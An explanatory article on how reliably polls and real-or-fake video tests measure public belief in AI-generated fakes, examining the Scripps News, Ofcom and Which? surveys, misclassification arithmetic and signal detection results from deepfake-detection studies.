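# How reliably surveys measure public belief in AI-generated fakes

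## What a survey can show about belief in AI-generated fakes

An AI-generated fake is an image, recording, video or text made or altered with AI to present something false as real. The best-known kind is the deepfake, in which a person appears to do or say something they did not. Polling firms, broadcasters, consumer groups and academics try to measure how many people these fakes deceive. Their results mostly reach the public as a headline estimate, the single percentage from a survey that is quoted in news reports and policy papers. Campaigners and officials use these percentages to argue for new rules.

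In October 2026, Rafferty's *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (2026) reported a typical result, from a poll by the American broadcaster Scripps News and the firm Talker Research. By itself, the figure shows only that about four in ten respondents picked a certain answer to a certain question, not that AI has fooled about four in ten people. Giving the survey answer that counts as belief, whether or not the respondent holds the belief, is called endorsement. The percentage can stand for public belief in fakes only if the respondents resemble the public, read the question and answered it sincerely, and held the belief before anyone asked about it. What the percentage shows also depends heavily on which question they answered.

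### Four questions that produce such figures

Scripps asked "have you been fooled?", which measures self-reported exposure, a respondent's own statement that they have seen, or been fooled by, a fake. Somebody who fell for a fake and never found out will say no, and somebody who wrongly suspects a genuine advert may say yes. The figure could therefore be too low or too high, and the answers don't show which.

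The question "is this claim true?" does not mention the fake, and respondents only mark a statement true or false. They may have seen the claim in a deepfake, heard it from a politician or a relative, or first read it in the questionnaire.

Academic experimenters often prefer to ask "how credible is this clip?", with answers on a scale. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) tested how distorted pictures, distorted sound and the small glitches that AI leaves in faces and voices affect these ratings. The glitches lowered them slightly but measurably. Part of the paper's reasoning was that people tend to trust material less when it is harder to process. If so, a low rating may reflect a poor picture as much as doubt about what the clip shows.

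The last question is whether a clip is real or AI-made. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), each participant watched 36 silent clips, 18 real and 18 AI-generated, without knowing the proportions, and labeled each one "real" or "AI-generated". Random guessing would get half of them right on average. Participants in such a test can mistake a fake for real or call a real item fake, which is known as a false alarm. A single accuracy score combines both errors, so it doesn't show whether people tend to believe fakes or doubt real items.

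The same person can fail one of these questions and pass another. Suppose an AI-made video shows a health minister announcing that a vaccine causes infertility. One viewer thinks the recording is genuine but rejects the claim because she thinks the minister is wrong. Another notices the odd lip movements and knows the video is fake, but believes the claim because he read it elsewhere. A "real or AI-made" question would count only the first viewer as fooled, while a true-or-false question about the vaccine would count only the second.

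Some researchers design their studies to separate people's judgment of a claim from their reaction to an AI label. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on social media, 1,354 people judged 24 simulated posts, six for each combination of image (human-made or AI) and claim (true or false). If only the false claims had come with AI images, the researchers could not have told whether participants were judging the claim or reacting to the label.

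In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. Viewers said separately whether they thought the video was a deepfake, whether its information was reliable and whether the politician was guilty. In the second of two experiments, the witness's credibility affected ratings of the information's reliability but not ratings of whether the video was fake, a difference that a survey with only one of these questions would not have shown.

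### Belief, inference and guess

Even when a survey question is clear, the answer may not reflect a belief the respondent already held. Luskin and Sood (2018), in *The Waters of Casablanca*, count people as misinformed only if they confidently believed a falsehood before they started the questionnaire. Many wrong answers do not meet that standard. Some are inferences that respondents make on the spot. For example, a person who knows only that Massachusetts leans heavily Democratic will say that a senator from the state is a Democrat. That is usually right, but it would have been wrong for Scott Brown, a Republican who had held one of the seats a few years earlier. Either way, the person had no prior belief about the senator. Other wrong answers are blind guesses.

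Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, calls a bad inference a "miseducated" guess. In one of his examples, a respondent marks a true claim about Donald Trump as false on the grounds that the media are always making up stories about Trump. The respondent is reasoning sincerely from existing beliefs, but did not hold this specific false belief before reading the question. Most of what polls pick up may well be guesses of one sort or another. *Misinformed?*, a Duke University dissertation, estimates that uncertain guesses outnumber firmly held false beliefs four to one.

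Arguments about AI-generated fakes depend on whether respondents held a belief before the survey, because only then could a fake they had already seen have caused it. Suppose a pollster asks whether a certain mayor was filmed taking a bribe, when the only such film is a deepfake. Three respondents click "true". The first saw the film and believed it, the second never saw it but thinks all mayors are corrupt, and the third has no idea. The headline estimate includes all three, but a ban on deepfakes could have changed only the first respondent's answer.

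The wording and layout of a question affect how often people guess. According to Luskin and Sood, guessing seems easier with two options than with four, and an opening such as "do you think…" invites people who know they don't know the answer to pick whatever seems most likely. A "real or AI-made" test is a partial exception, because researchers want to measure the judgement people make on the spot. Inferring the answer is therefore not a problem in such a test, but blind guessing still is.

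Researchers can estimate how much endorsement does not come from prior belief by including a placebo claim, a false statement they invented. Respondents cannot have seen it before the survey, so anyone who endorses it is inferring, guessing or not paying attention. Drug researchers have used the same method since the 1970s. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (Litman, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early study in which 4% of respondents reported taking a drug that did not exist.

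### Why people give answers they do not believe

Survey answers may not reflect what respondents believe, either because respondents don't know the answer or for three other reasons. The first is acquiescence bias, the tendency to answer "true", "agree" or "yes" whatever the statement says. Researchers measure it by giving some respondents the statement and others its opposite. The second is inattention, when respondents answer without reading or thinking about the question. Litman and colleagues report that problem respondents in online panels lean towards "yes", which is often the answer that counts as belief, so they can inflate measured belief rather than just add random noise. The third is expressive responding, which means knowingly giving a false answer to show loyalty or hostility to a political side. Researchers can test whether respondents know better than they say by paying them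 for correct answers, a method called incentivised accuracy.

How the pollster finds respondents affects how common these problems are. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take paid online surveys. For a probability panel, the pollster recruits people at random from the whole population, for instance by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* acknowledges that opt-in samples can do about as well as traditional ones for some purposes, such as election polling. But it also describes a problem caused by people who rush through surveys for the reward, which is worst when the attitude being measured is rare.

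AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 American adults from a probability panel and found that 35% expect AI to make it harder to correct false information. This is good evidence of what Americans expect from AI, but even with a better panel, a question about expectations doesn't measure how many people have believed a fake.

### How small errors produce large percentages

All these errors can go into one piece of arithmetic. Let the detection rate be the share of real believers whom the survey records as believers, and let the false-positive rate be the share of non-believers whom it also records as believers. (A false positive is the survey's mistake about a respondent. A false alarm is a respondent's mistake about a clip.) Then:

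reported share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Suppose 5% of the public hold the belief, and a survey has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 respondents, the survey detects 45 of the 50 believers, but 95 of the 950 non-believers also give the believing answer. The reported figure is therefore 14%, nearly three times the true share, and about two thirds of the people counted as believers do not hold the belief. If half the public hold it instead, the survey misses 50 believers and wrongly adds 50 non-believers, so the reported figure is correct.

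| True share | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% |

At the same error rates, a survey overstates rare beliefs the most, because there are more non-believers who can answer wrongly. In this example, the survey understates beliefs held by more than 50% of people.

A false-positive rate of 10% is fairly high but plausible. *It's JAMA time, baby!* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, repeats two comparisons that David Hemenway published in 1997. Fewer than 3% of American households bought the magazine *Sports Illustrated*, yet 15% of survey respondents claimed to be current subscribers. Even if every real subscriber said so, about 12% of everyone else must have falsely claimed to subscribe. Members of the National Rifle Association made up about 1.5% of adults, while 4–10% of respondents in telephone surveys claimed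 to be paying members. The same reasoning gives a false-positive rate between 2.5% and 8.6%. Some of these respondents may have misremembered rather than answered carelessly, but the effect on the percentage is the same. It is also much easier for people to know whether they subscribe to a magazine than whether they have fallen for a fake.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can estimate the true share by subtracting the false-positive rate from the reported share, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. Medical researchers have done this since Rogan and Gladen set out the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). If a survey reports 40% and the detection rate is 90%, the true share is 37.5% with a false-positive rate of 10%, about 17% with a rate of 30%, and zero with a rate of 40%. The reported 40% is therefore fairly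 accurate when false positives are uncommon but useless as an estimate when they are common, and readers can't tell which applies from the headline figure alone.

The correction is also only as accurate as the error rates used in it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty arises because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

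False positives are harder to measure for belief than for HIV, because a laboratory can establish who has HIV but not who believes a claim. Reversed wordings, placebo claims and payments for accuracy provide only indirect estimates of how often people endorse claims they do not believe. These rates may also differ between groups. If young people answer more carelessly than old people, for example, a survey can show a difference in gullibility between them that does not exist.

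### From exposure to harm

In the simplest account of how a fake causes harm, it reaches someone, that person believes it and acts on the belief, and the action hurts somebody. Belief is only one of these steps, and surveys measure some of them much better than others.

Surveys rely on people's memories to measure exposure, and in *Trump's Big Lie*, Graham calls self-reports of media exposure notoriously unreliable. Studies that record what people look at tend to find less exposure to false news than polls of belief suggest. In one study he cites, untrustworthy websites made up about 6% of Americans' online news diet in 2016. That figure covers false news in general and predates deepfakes, so it doesn't measure exposure to AI-generated fakes today. Graham thinks each poll question about false beliefs needs its own test, and that some pass.

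Surveys measure belief by asking whether people endorse a claim, which has the problems described above, and they mostly measure action by asking what people intend to do. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 studies and treats effects on belief, memory and behaviour separately. Several of the experiments it lists recorded whether participants intended to share a video, but people who intend to share a video may not do so. A false belief also does not always change what people do. Luskin and Sood give the example of American voters who opposed Barack Obama's health care law in the false belief that it set up "death panels". Some of them would have opposed it even if they had known all the facts. Luskin and Sood argue that what matters for a democracy is whether a falsehood, on balance, moves people away from the choices they would make if fully informed,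 which cannot be determined from the percentage of people who believe it.

A survey question about belief does not measure harm, and a fake can do harm without being believed. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor points out that voters who know an advert is synthetic may still end up disliking the person in it. The election-law scholar Nathaniel Persily worries less about people falling for fakes than about bad actors dismissing real material as fake. The advantage they gain by doing so is usually called the liar's dividend. This seems to happen in practice. Ching and colleagues describe a study of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine in which the most common deepfake-related misinformation was people calling real footage a deepfake. A poll that counted only those who had believed a fake would have recorded all of these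 people as not fooled.

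## The Scripps News poll of voters who say AI adverts fooled them

The headline of Rafferty's *Scripps News poll* (2026) put the share of voters who said AI adverts had fooled them at 40% when the story went online at 8 a.m. Eastern time on 14 October 2026, about three weeks before the midterm elections. By 9.22 that morning, the headline on the website of WXYZ, a Scripps station in Detroit, gave the share as 43%, although the web address still contained the number 40. Neither version explains the change in its headline or summary. Somebody probably corrected a mistake or switched to another way of counting. The change can't be due to chance differences between samples, because nobody could have run a second survey in little more than an hour.

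The headline is about voters whom AI adverts fooled, but the summary is about Americans "confused or even fooled" by them. If the 43% includes people who said they were only confused, the headline overstates even what respondents said. The 43% could also be a share of all voters or only of those who remember seeing an AI advert. If 70% of voters remembered seeing one and 60% of those said it fooled them, an editor could correctly report either 60% or 42%.

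The exact question would settle some of this, but the headline and summary omit it, along with the number of respondents and the interview dates. It is unclear whether Talker Research has published these details for this poll. Such details are standard. The University of Michigan's advice on reading polls lists the sponsor, the population, the sample design and size, any weighting, the interview mode and dates, and a copy of the questionnaire. Talker Research belongs to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's Transparency Initiative, which promotes this sort of disclosure.

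### How Talker Research finds respondents

Talker Research's *Process + methodology* describes how the company usually runs its surveys. The company recruits from opt-in panels and from what it calls "programmatic" sources, where people doing something else online can take a survey for a virtual reward. Respondents earn points worth a small amount of money. Talker Research sets quotas so that the sample has the intended mix of people, and it does not weight the results afterwards.

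Quotas can give a sample the right number of women or pensioners, but they don't ensure that those women and pensioners resemble others in the country. People who take online surveys for rewards probably spend more time online than most, so they may see more AI adverts, which would increase the share who have been fooled at some point. They may also be better at recognising AI adverts, which could reduce that share. Readers can't tell from the published percentage which effect is larger.

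Talker Research screens out bots and duplicate respondents, checks written answers for irrelevant text and removes anyone who finishes in less than a third of the median time. These checks are useful but fairly lenient. If the median is six minutes, a person who clicks through in two and a half minutes stays in the sample.

### Who can report having been fooled

A better sample would not solve the main problem, which is that some fooled voters don't know it and some voters who suspect an advert are wrong. Here is an invented example with 1,000 voters, of whom AI adverts have fooled 450:

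| | Says "yes, fooled" | Says "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advert fooled them | 200 | 250 | 450 |
| No AI advert fooled them | 230 | 320 | 550 |
| Total | 430 | 570 | 1,000 |

The poll's figure of 43% is close to the true 45% only because two errors happen to nearly cancel out. The poll counts 230 people who were not fooled and misses 250 who were. More than half of the people who say AI adverts fooled them are wrong.

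A worse problem in this example is that the poll's figure would barely change with the share of voters fooled, which it is supposed to measure. About 44% of the fooled voters say "yes" (200 of 450), and so do about 42% of the others (230 of 550). At those rates, the figure would be 44% if AI adverts fooled 900 of the 1,000 voters and 42% if they fooled nobody.

The real rates may be further apart, and nobody has published them for this poll. Without them, 43% is compatible with any true share from zero to 100%. It would be a minimum if nobody said "yes" by mistake, and a maximum if everyone fooled by an AI advert had since found out. Neither assumption is believable. The second is especially weak for the best fakes, because viewers are least likely to discover them, so the reported figure could fall as fakes improve.

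Some respondents may get round the problem by guessing. A voter who remembers no particular advert might reason that, with so many AI adverts around, one must have fooled them. That reasoning is sensible and may be right, but the answer then depends on the voter's impression of how common AI adverts are, which may come mostly from the news.

The word "fooled" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the footage or to the claim. For example, two viewers might both have mistaken an AI-made video for ordinary film when it showed a candidate reading out the candidate's real posts. Even if they agreed about what happened, one could tell the poll they were fooled because the footage was fake, while the other could say they weren't because the posts were real.

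### How many AI adverts there were to see

Voters had opportunities to be fooled. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 political adverts that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI by 4 September, with just under $80 million spent on them. The project, a university group that tracks political advertising, calls this an undercount. It found the adverts by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for signs of AI in the adverts it already monitored, so it could easily have missed one that looked genuine, carried no disclaimer and attracted no press coverage. Spending had reached $187 million by the end of the campaign, according to a count by the journalism institute Poynter, reported in Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Poynter also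 found that 90% of the adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups.

These totals measure the use of AI, and many uses deceive nobody, such as an AI-made cartoon or an artificial background behind a real speech. Many of the adverts also disclose their use of AI. The Wesleyan Media Project had found 33 such adverts by May, and 48% of them carried a disclaimer, according to its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. Franz and Ridout blame a patchwork of state laws for the many adverts with no disclosure in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026). At least 29 states had banned or restricted AI in campaign adverts by then, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026).

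This makes it hard to judge such laws by polling. A disclaimer tells viewers that they are watching AI, so if a state starts requiring disclaimers, more residents may report having seen AI adverts even if campaigns run no more of them. Some may also realise that an earlier, unlabelled advert had fooled them. The law would then seem to have made things worse, even though it had only informed people better.

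### The 2024 polls of exposure

Two older polls asked whether people had seen fakes, which is an easier question than whether a fake had fooled them. In June 2024 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, interviewed 2,000 people aged 16 and over. Its report *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024) found that 43% said they had seen at least one deepfake online in the previous six months, which matches the Scripps figure by coincidence. Ofcom used "deepfake" broadly, for any picture, video or audio clip made with AI to look real.

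Only 9% of the same age group were confident that they could identify a deepfake. Even if all of them were among the 43% who reported seeing one, at least 34% of the group, or about four in five of those who reported exposure, were not confident of recognising what they said they had seen. They may still have been right, since some fakes are obvious jokes and others come with a label or a news report. Exposure figures also count jokes that everyone understood together with successful frauds. Among children aged 8 to 15, half of whom said they had seen a deepfake, the most common kind was "funny or satirical", at 58%, ahead of scam adverts at 32%.

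Self-reports are more trustworthy when respondents know the facts independently. Among 151 adults who told Ofcom they thought they had seen a sexual deepfake, 6% said it showed themselves. These people know what they have and haven't done, so they don't need to examine the image closely to tell whether it is fake. But the sample is small, since 6% of 151 is about nine people.

Morning Consult conducted the other poll, surveying 2,001 registered American voters on 16–19 October 2024 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy. MacKenzie announced in *Polling Shows Most Voters Say They’ve Been Exposed to AI Misinformation* that 55% of voters said they had come across AI-generated fake information during that year's presidential election. The group's president concluded that AI misinformation was "everywhere", and the announcement also gave the number of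 states with no law on AI in political content.

The 55% is hard to explain by advertising. Deck puts the 2026 spending on AI-generated adverts at more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, which implies that campaigns spent about $60,000 at most in 2024. At, say, $10 per thousand views, that would buy six million views in an election with more than 150 million voters. Most people who reported exposure were presumably thinking of something else, such as social media posts, fakes they had seen in news reports, or ordinary falsehoods they blamed on AI. The comparison shows that people can report a lot of AI misinformation in a year with very few AI adverts, but it doesn't prove that 55% was too high, because some of those people would have seen real fakes elsewhere. The poll's margin of error, two percentage points either way, covers only chance in choosing respondents, not these uncertainties.

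### Recognition, memory and news coverage

Answers to an exposure question depend on both how much AI content people came across and how much of it they recognised. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tests draft questionnaires on language models playing the part of respondents. One question tested was how often people had encountered AI-made content in the past 30 days. A simulated respondent who knew little about AI chose "rarely", reasoning that it would be bad at spotting such content, while one who knew a lot chose "often", reasoning that it would notice more.

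Simulated respondents can't show how often real people reason this way. Hazra and colleagues argue that this isn't necessary, because a question open to incompatible readings is defective no matter who comes up with them. That seems right about the wording, but it doesn't show how large the error is in an actual poll. The tool's suggested fix was to ask about content that respondents "believed" was AI-made, whether or not they could be certain. The new wording describes more accurately what the question measures, but the answers still can't show how much AI content people saw.

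A little arithmetic gives a sense of how large the error could be. If a voter sees *n* adverts and thinks each one is AI-made with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one supposed AI advert is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The numbers below are invented:

| What each voter sees | Chance of thinking each one is AI | Share who report seeing an AI advert |
|---|---|---|
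| 10 AI adverts | 5% | 40% |
| 2 AI adverts | 23% | 41% |
| 10 AI adverts | 10% | 65% |
| 100 genuine adverts | 0.5% | 39% |

Voters in the first row see five times as many AI adverts as those in the second, yet report almost the same exposure. Voters in the third row see the same number as those in the first but are twice as likely to recognise them, and the reported share is 25 points higher. In the last and most troubling row, voters see no AI adverts and wrongly suspect only one genuine advert in 200. They see so many genuine adverts that even this low rate of false alarms produces a headline estimate of about 40%.

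Memory adds further errors, because people forget most adverts within days and tend to remember striking events as more recent than they were. When asked about the past six months, they may report a fake they saw last year. News reports about a deepfake usually show part of it, so viewers can truthfully say they have seen the fake even if they only saw it while a journalist explained that it was fake. Coverage can also show people that something they had believed was false. A poll taken just after a well-publicised case will therefore tend to find more exposure than one taken just before it, which is one reason the missing interview dates matter.

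### What repeated polls could track

The best argument for these polls is that they measure perceptions, which are worth knowing about. Respondents know best whether they think an AI advert fooled them, even if they may be wrong. If the share of voters who feel deceived doubled between elections, campaigns and broadcasters would have good reason to care, particularly if those voters also began to dismiss real footage as fake. To track such changes, pollsters have to ask the same question at regular intervals, of people recruited in the same way, so a single reading of 43% is at most a starting point.

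Several polls from 2026 measure confidence or worry directly and don't claim to measure exposure. YouGov's *How confident are you that you can tell* (2026) asked Americans in November about recognising AI-made adverts. AP-NORC found that 20% of American adults thought it was easy to check whether AI-generated information was accurate. In a March survey by Marist University, cited by FiftyPlusOne, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. That 85% is less likely than the Scripps result to be mistaken for a count of people whom AI has deceived.

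### Checking the answers against records

To learn how many voters AI adverts really fooled, researchers would need to know what each respondent had seen. Volunteers could install software that logs the websites they visit, or donate a copy of what a social media platform showed them. Researchers could then compare these records with a list of known AI adverts, such as the Wesleyan list, and work out who could have been fooled.

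Researchers would still have to find out what the volunteers believed. It would be best to ask them soon after the advert appeared, using a question about its content ("did this candidate say this?") to avoid hinting that it might be fake. Later, the same people would answer the Scripps question. Researchers could then fill in all four cells of the two-by-two table and calculate how often fooled and unfooled voters say "yes". They could use those two rates to correct the percentages from ordinary polls, if the volunteers resembled other voters.

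That last condition is hard to meet, since people who agree to share their browsing are unusual. The records would also miss television, and people may not have noticed an advert that appeared on their screen. A pollster who can't afford any of this could at least ask everyone who says "yes" which advert it was and how they found out. Checking those descriptions against known adverts would show roughly how many "yes" answers were right, but nothing about the voters who are still fooled.

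## The Which? test of telling real videos from fake ones

Researchers can show people videos already known to be real or fake and check their answers, instead of asking whether a fake has ever fooled them. The British consumer group Which? commissioned such a test from the polling firm Deltapoll, which surveyed 514 UK adults online on 6–9 March 2026 and weighted the results to represent the adult population. Which? chose two deepfakes and two genuine videos. Each respondent watched a random three of the four and was asked to say which were real and which were fake.

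The headline estimate was that 70% of people misclassified at least one of their three videos. This includes people whose only mistake was to call a real video fake, so it isn't the share whom deepfakes fooled. Which? used the estimate to argue that Ofcom should act against social media companies that don't block scam adverts.

### Why most people fail

According to the press release, 8% of respondents got every video wrong and 21% got one right. By subtraction, 41% got two right and 30% got all three. Respondents therefore averaged 1.93 correct answers out of three, or about 64%. The table compares these results with three imaginary groups, whose members have the same chance of being right on every video.

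| Videos right | Which? respondents | Coin-flippers | Right 64% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 12.5% | 5% | 1% |
| One | 21% | 37.5% | 25% | 10% |
| Two | 41% | 37.5% | 44% | 38% |
| All three | 30% | 12.5% | 27% | 51% |
| "Failed" | 70% | 87.5% | 73% | 49% |

The respondents did clearly better than people guessing at random, 87.5% of whom would fail. But people who are right 80% of the time would still fail 49% of the time, so the failure rate could look alarming even if the public were fairly good at telling real videos from fake ones.

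If *p* is the chance of judging each video correctly and *n* is the number of videos, the share of people who fail by getting at least one wrong is 1 − *p*^*n*. At 64% accuracy, 36% of people fail a test with one video, 73% fail with three and 99% fail with ten. A pollster can therefore raise the reported failure rate just by adding videos. In an eight-video quiz by the financial comparison site Finder, Generation Z averaged 5.7 correct answers, yet Finder's spokesperson said that virtually nobody got them all right. Someone with that average accuracy has about a 7% chance of a perfect score.

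The 70% also includes both people who believed a fake and people who doubted a real video. Every set of three videos contained at least one fake and one real video. If everyone had to answer "real" or "fake" each time, the 8% who got everything wrong must have made both mistakes. The other 62% who failed could have made either. The share who took at least one deepfake for real could therefore be from 8% to 70%, and Which? gave no breakdown that would narrow this down.

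In the same survey, half of the social media users said they believed they saw deepfakes at least once a day, and Which? converted that share into 26 million adults. The figure relies on self-reports from people who, according to the survey, misjudge about one video in three.

### What four videos can represent

With 514 respondents, the margin of error on the 70% is about four percentage points either way. That margin covers chance in selecting people but not in selecting videos, and there were only four videos. Suppose respondents were right 75% of the time on three of the videos and 32% of the time on the fourth, which gives the same average of 64%. About 76% of respondents would fail. If Which? had replaced the hard video with another easy one, 58% would fail, although the public would be just as good at spotting fakes.

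Differences this large between videos are realistic. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier video experiments with average accuracy from 58% to 89%. In another experiment, people caught 71% of the fakes that the researchers had classed as easy and 25% of those classed as very difficult. Neither set can show how often the public would recognise the deepfakes it meets. For that, researchers would need a random sample of those deepfakes, weighted by how many people see each one, and nobody has a complete list to sample from.

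Which? took its videos from social media, so the fakes were at least ones that somebody had used. Which? (2026) reported that both deepfakes had led to phishing websites designed to steal personal and payment details. One was an advert that appeared to come from the pharmacy chain Boots. Scam adverts are a sensible choice for a consumer group, but they provide little evidence about political deepfakes or AI-made footage of a war.

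Using videos found online also makes it harder to be sure of the correct answers. Boots confirmed that it had not made the advert, and the logo on the woman's uniform changed slightly during the video, which is good evidence of AI. Other cases were less clear. Which? sent eight videos it considered fake to a team at Kingston University, whose tools identified only three as conclusively fake. Another expert analysed three of the eight and concluded that all were fake, but the Kingston team had judged the same three to be real. Researchers can only score respondents if somebody has established the answers by other means, such as making the fakes themselves.

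### Separating skill from suspicion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people can tell two things apart and which answer they favour. Suppose every video gives a viewer some impression of fakeness, from weak to strong. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, so the viewer has to pick a threshold and call everything above it fake. The hit rate is the share of fakes that the viewer calls fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real videos that the viewer calls fake. A more suspicious viewer has a lower threshold, which raises both rates.

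Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart the average impressions of fakes and real videos are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A viewer who can't tell fakes from real videos at all has a d′ of zero. The viewer's leaning, called the criterion or *c*, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is positive for viewers who lean towards "real" and negative for those who lean towards "fake".

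Here are four invented viewers, each of whom watches 100 fakes and 100 real videos:

| Viewer | Fakes called fake | Real videos called fake | Accuracy | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50 | 16 | 67% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | 69 | 31 | 69% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 84 | 50 | 67% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Indiscriminate | 84 | 84 | 50% | 0 | −1.0 |

The trusting and suspicious viewers are equally skilled, but a study that reported only accuracy on fakes would score the trusting viewer at 50% and the suspicious one at 84%. The indiscriminate viewer, who has no skill, would score the same as the suspicious one. A media-literacy campaign that turned trusting viewers into suspicious ones would look like a success by this measure, even though they would doubt more without being any better at telling real videos from fakes.

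Which? published neither rate, so nobody can calculate d′ from its figures. If respondents had no bias towards answering "real" or "fake", 64% accuracy would correspond to a d′ of about 0.7, which means they had some ability to tell the videos apart, but real and fake ones often looked alike to them.

### Results with newer video generators

Several recent studies do report both rates. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the most comparable to the Which? test. It tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each watched 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Average accuracy was 62.5%, very close to the Which? result, and participants showed no overall bias toward answering "real" or "fake".

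*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used five-second silent clips of one person speaking, and most of its volunteers were students at technical universities. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had 20 reviewers judge videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies. The table gives their results alongside those of *Synthetic Realities*, the experiment with 36 silent clips. The d′ values are calculated from the overall percentages.

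| Study | Fakes called fake | Real videos called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Realities* | 57% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Xue and colleagues | 61.5% | 36.5% | 0.64 |
| Shykula and colleagues | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |
| Liang and colleagues | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.01 |

Shykula and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", describe catching 52.6% of fakes as barely above chance, but that figure should be compared with 24%, not 50%. These viewers called only 24% of real videos fake, so they would have called about the same share of fakes fake if they had been unable to tell the difference. They had the lowest accuracy on fakes of the four groups, but the second-highest d′.

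The paper's supplement correctly compares the detection rate for each generator with the false-alarm rate. Viewers caught 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 had made from a real opening frame, about the same as the false-alarm rate, so they couldn't tell these clips from real footage. At the other extreme, they caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0.

People's ability to spot fakes has also declined over time. The same volunteers judged fakes from CelebDF++, a collection built largely from older methods such as face-swapping, and caught 74.5% of them with almost the same rate of false alarms. Their d′ was about 1.35, compared with 0.77 for the newer fakes. Detection fell even more sharply for one company's software. In *Synthetic Realities*, participants recognised 79% of the clips made from still images with an earlier LTX model, compared with 25% for a newer version in the later study.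 The two studies used different viewers and scenes, so the newer version may not account for the whole drop. Still, any figure for "AI video" can go out of date within months, and generators have improved again since most of these researchers made their clips.

Signal detection also corrects the claim in *Synthetic Realities* of a general bias towards assuming that videos are AI-made. Participants called 57% of the fakes and 36% of the real clips AI-generated, so fewer than half of all their answers were "AI-generated". The bias does appear in nature scenes, where participants got only about 48% of the real clips right. A national poll could therefore make the public look suspicious if it used landscapes, or trusting if it used people talking.

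In the study of crisis videos, the reviewers caught 75.8% of the clips from one generator, OmniWeaving, but only 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. Of the 16,038 fakes, 633 fooled all five people who judged them. A researcher who built a short test from only those 633 could conclude that nobody can spot a deepfake. The reviewers were unusually practised, averaging more than 2,000 judgements each, so members of the public might do worse.

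The other videos in a test can affect how many fakes people flag. In *SynthForensics* (2026), raters compared fakes from a new collection with videos from older ones, and flagged 31% of the new fakes when the comparison videos came from one older collection and 45% when they came from another. A fake probably looks more convincing next to a bad fake than a good one.

Fakes are also easier to identify when shown beside real content. The 36 observers in *Real or Synthetic?* (2026) saw real and AI-made content in pairs and reliably picked out the AI-made item. By the standard formula, a viewer with a d′ of 0.66 and no bias toward either answer would be right about 63% of the time on single videos and 68% of the time on pairs. People scrolling through social media rarely see the genuine version beside the fake.

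Short tests are also poor at identifying who is easy to fool. In the study by Xue and colleagues, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. If all of them had been equally skilled, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 11 points over 18 videos. Luck matters far more with only three videos, so it would be a mistake to treat the 30% who passed the Which? test as skilled detectors.

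### What happens without a warning

All these participants knew that some of the videos might be fake. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, also tested people who didn't know. They showed 1,093 people in the UK clips of the actor Tom Cruise, including a deepfake by the visual effects artist Chris Ume. Because the study used only one deepfake, made with older technology, it can't show how many people would spot a fake today. It is more useful as evidence about warnings.

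Two groups received no warning. One watched five real clips, and the other watched four of those clips plus the deepfake. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. Of those who had seen only real clips, 34.1% said yes, compared with 32.9% of those who had seen the deepfake.

The deepfake seemed no odder to viewers than the real clip it replaced. This is good evidence that most unwarned viewers didn't notice it, though the margin of error leaves room for a true increase of about five points. "Out of the ordinary" could also mean many things besides fake, and in both groups the clip people most often picked as odd was real. The deepfake came second in the group that saw it, so a few viewers may have noticed something.

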